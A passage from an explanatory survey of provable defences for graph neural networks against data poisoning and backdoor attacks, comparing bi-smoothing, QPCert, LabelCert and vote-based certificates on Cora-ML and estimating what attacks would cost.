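Suppose the attacker adds ten nodes with five links each. With $p_n$ at 0.9 and $p_e$ at 0.8, $\tilde p$ is 0.91, and a lead of just over 10 percentage points is enough to make a vote safe. If the defender deleted only edges, with the same probability of 0.8, the chance of removing all 50 links would be about 1 in 70,000, and no vote could be safe.

These settings also delete nearly all the genuine edges. An edge between existing nodes survives only if neither of its nodes has all its edges deleted and the edge is not itself deleted, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. An average copy keeps about 17 of the 8,416 edges in the full Cora-ML graph.

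Lai and colleagues tested two versions. In one, every model votes on the target. In the other, a model abstains if the target has no links left in its copy of the graph, which lets the defender keep more edges. The table shows percentages for Cora-ML, with at most five links per new node. An ordinary GCN was 81.6% accurate.

| Version | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, 10 new nodes | Certified, 20 | Certified, 30 | Certified, 50 |
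|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models vote | 57.1 | 31.1 | 19.4 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Some abstain | 78.4 | 53.3 | 42.9 | 30.0 | 2.1 |

Abstention gives much better results but requires the additional assumption that the attacker never gives a node more new links than it originally had. This assumption excludes attackers who surround a poorly connected target with fake neighbours, a tactic that accounted for much of AFGSM's success.

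The guarantee is also probabilistic. It holds with 99% confidence because the defender estimates the vote shares from 1,000 models. PGNNCert's proofs don't rely on such an estimate. When Li and colleagues compared the methods, PGNNCert's node-centric version had higher certified accuracy than both versions of bi-smoothing. The node-centric version also needs far fewer models and sets no limit on links.

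Bi-smoothing may have an advantage over PGNNCert, which excludes fake nodes with training labels, like those in NIPA. Its proof should cover these nodes because each model leaves isolated nodes out of training, so a fake node that loses all its links cannot affect that model even if it is labelled.

### Small feature edits and the neural tangent kernel

The methods so far assume that a change can completely alter any model it reaches, so they give no useful guarantee if an attacker can slightly edit every labelled node. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduces QPCert, which instead assumes a limit on how much each node's features can change and works out how those changes would affect training.

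It relies on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix Q whose entry $Q_{ti}$ measures how strongly training on node i affects the output for node t. In a very wide network, this matrix stays almost constant during training. With a suitable loss, the network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose behaviour is easier to analyse. For two classes, written +1 and −1, the output for node t is

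$$f(t)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training node i and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives it. The sign of the output determines the class.

For example, a target's output might depend on two labelled nodes, one from each class, that both have weight 1. If the kernel entries are 0.8 for the positive node and 0.3 for the negative one, the output is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If feature edits can change each entry by at most 0.1, the lowest possible output is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is still positive, so the prediction is safe. If they can change each entry by up to 0.3, the lowest possible output is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so there is no guarantee.

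Editing the features also changes the weights $\alpha_i$, so QPCert searches for the worst output over all the kernel entries and weights that training could produce. This search is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These binary variables record whether each weight is at its minimum or maximum. If the worst output still has the original sign, no permitted edit can change the prediction.

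Certifying a node can take a lot of computing time. With 20 labels in two classes, the certification problem has 541 variables, and each node takes between a few seconds and a minute. With Cora-ML's seven classes and 140 labels, each class requires a problem with 20,581 variables, and one node can take up to ten hours.

QPCert gave useful guarantees even when the attacker could edit every labelled node. GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a model that ignores links, the reverse of the usual result for edge attacks. This is probably because a GNN averages the edited features with those of clean neighbours. On synthetic graphs, more links increased certified accuracy when the edits were small but reduced it when they were large.

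The certificate requires continuous features and clean links and labels. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced Cora-ML's word lists with 384-number vectors from a language model. The guarantee therefore covers changes to the vectors up to a set limit, but doesn't show how much text an attacker could rewrite within that limit. It is exact only for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for sufficiently wide ones. The method also treats each kernel entry as if it could change independently, so it can fail to certify predictions that are safe.

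QPCert covers backdoors in which the attacker edits the features of training nodes and later the target's features. It does not cover the triggers used by UGBA or BA-Logic, because these triggers add nodes and links.

### Exact certificates for labels

False labels are easier to analyse in this way because the kernel depends only on links and features. If these are clean, the attacker can't change Q. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses this in LabelCert, a method that needs no approximation beyond assuming a sufficiently wide network. It determines whether any of the permitted label changes would change the prediction.

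LabelCert is practical only for small training sets. Gosch, Chen and colleagues compared it with ST-GPA on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of labels changed, certified accuracy was 68.7% for LabelCert and 66.5% for ST-GPA. With 10% changed, it was 32.6% for LabelCert and 36.2% for ST-GPA. Only the comparison at 10% is informative, because ST-GPA's result at 5% varied by about 18 points between runs. ST-GPA can do better than LabelCert, even though LabelCert is exact, because LabelCert certifies one wide GNN, while ST-GPA certifies the vote of many smaller ones, which may be harder to poison.

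A defender can also combine the two approaches. Partition and vote assumes that one false label can change a model's vote. Suppose the defender can prove that changing the vote of any of the 50 models in the earlier example takes at least three false labels. If ties favour the leader, the attacker must switch eight models to overturn the 32–18 vote, which now takes at least 24 false labels. The guarantee therefore rises from seven false labels to 23.

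*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) did this for images. On CIFAR-10, ten models with such proofs could withstand 26.5% more false labels, at the median, than 1,000 models without them. Splitting the training data into fewer parts would suit graphs well, since each model would keep more labels. But the faster version of LabelCert that makes this possible reduces accuracy on clean data, and the researchers didn't test it on graphs.

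### Comparing the guarantees

The table summarises what each method assumes and offers. The accuracy figures are for Cora-ML without an attack unless noted otherwise, and the studies used different training sets.

| Method | What may change | What must stay clean | Size of the guarantee | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA, labels | training labels | links, features, set of nodes | up to 40 labels with 80 models | little or none |
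| ST-GPA, edges | links between existing nodes | labels, features, set of nodes | up to 400 edges with 800 models | a few points |
| PGNNCert | links; unlabelled nodes and their features | labels; features of labelled nodes and the target | up to 25 altered models out of 50 | 73% to 68% |
| Bi-smoothing, some abstain | new nodes with few links each | existing nodes, links and labels | 53.3% certified against 10 nodes with 5 links each | 81.6% to 78.4% |
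| QPCert | features, within a set distance | links, labels, set of nodes | can allow edits to every labelled node | none from splitting data; needs a very wide network |
| LabelCert | training labels | links, features, set of nodes | 68.7% certified with 5% of labels changed, two classes | as for QPCert |

None of these methods covers an attacker who can change links, features and labels together, as an editor of an open knowledge graph can.

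The value of a guarantee also depends on how much the changes it covers would cost an attacker. With 50 models, node-centric PGNNCert can cover at most 25 new nodes. On X or Instagram, an attacker could exceed this limit by paying less than $3 for phone confirmations, if the platform doesn't remove the accounts. In a citation graph, 25 papers from a paper mill would cost between $25,000 and $625,000.

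Training more models would raise the limit, but a vote can withstand changes to at most half its models, so the number needed grows with the attack. A defender would have to train at least two million models to cover the about one million new accounts in a 5% attack on Wang and Gong's Twitter network.
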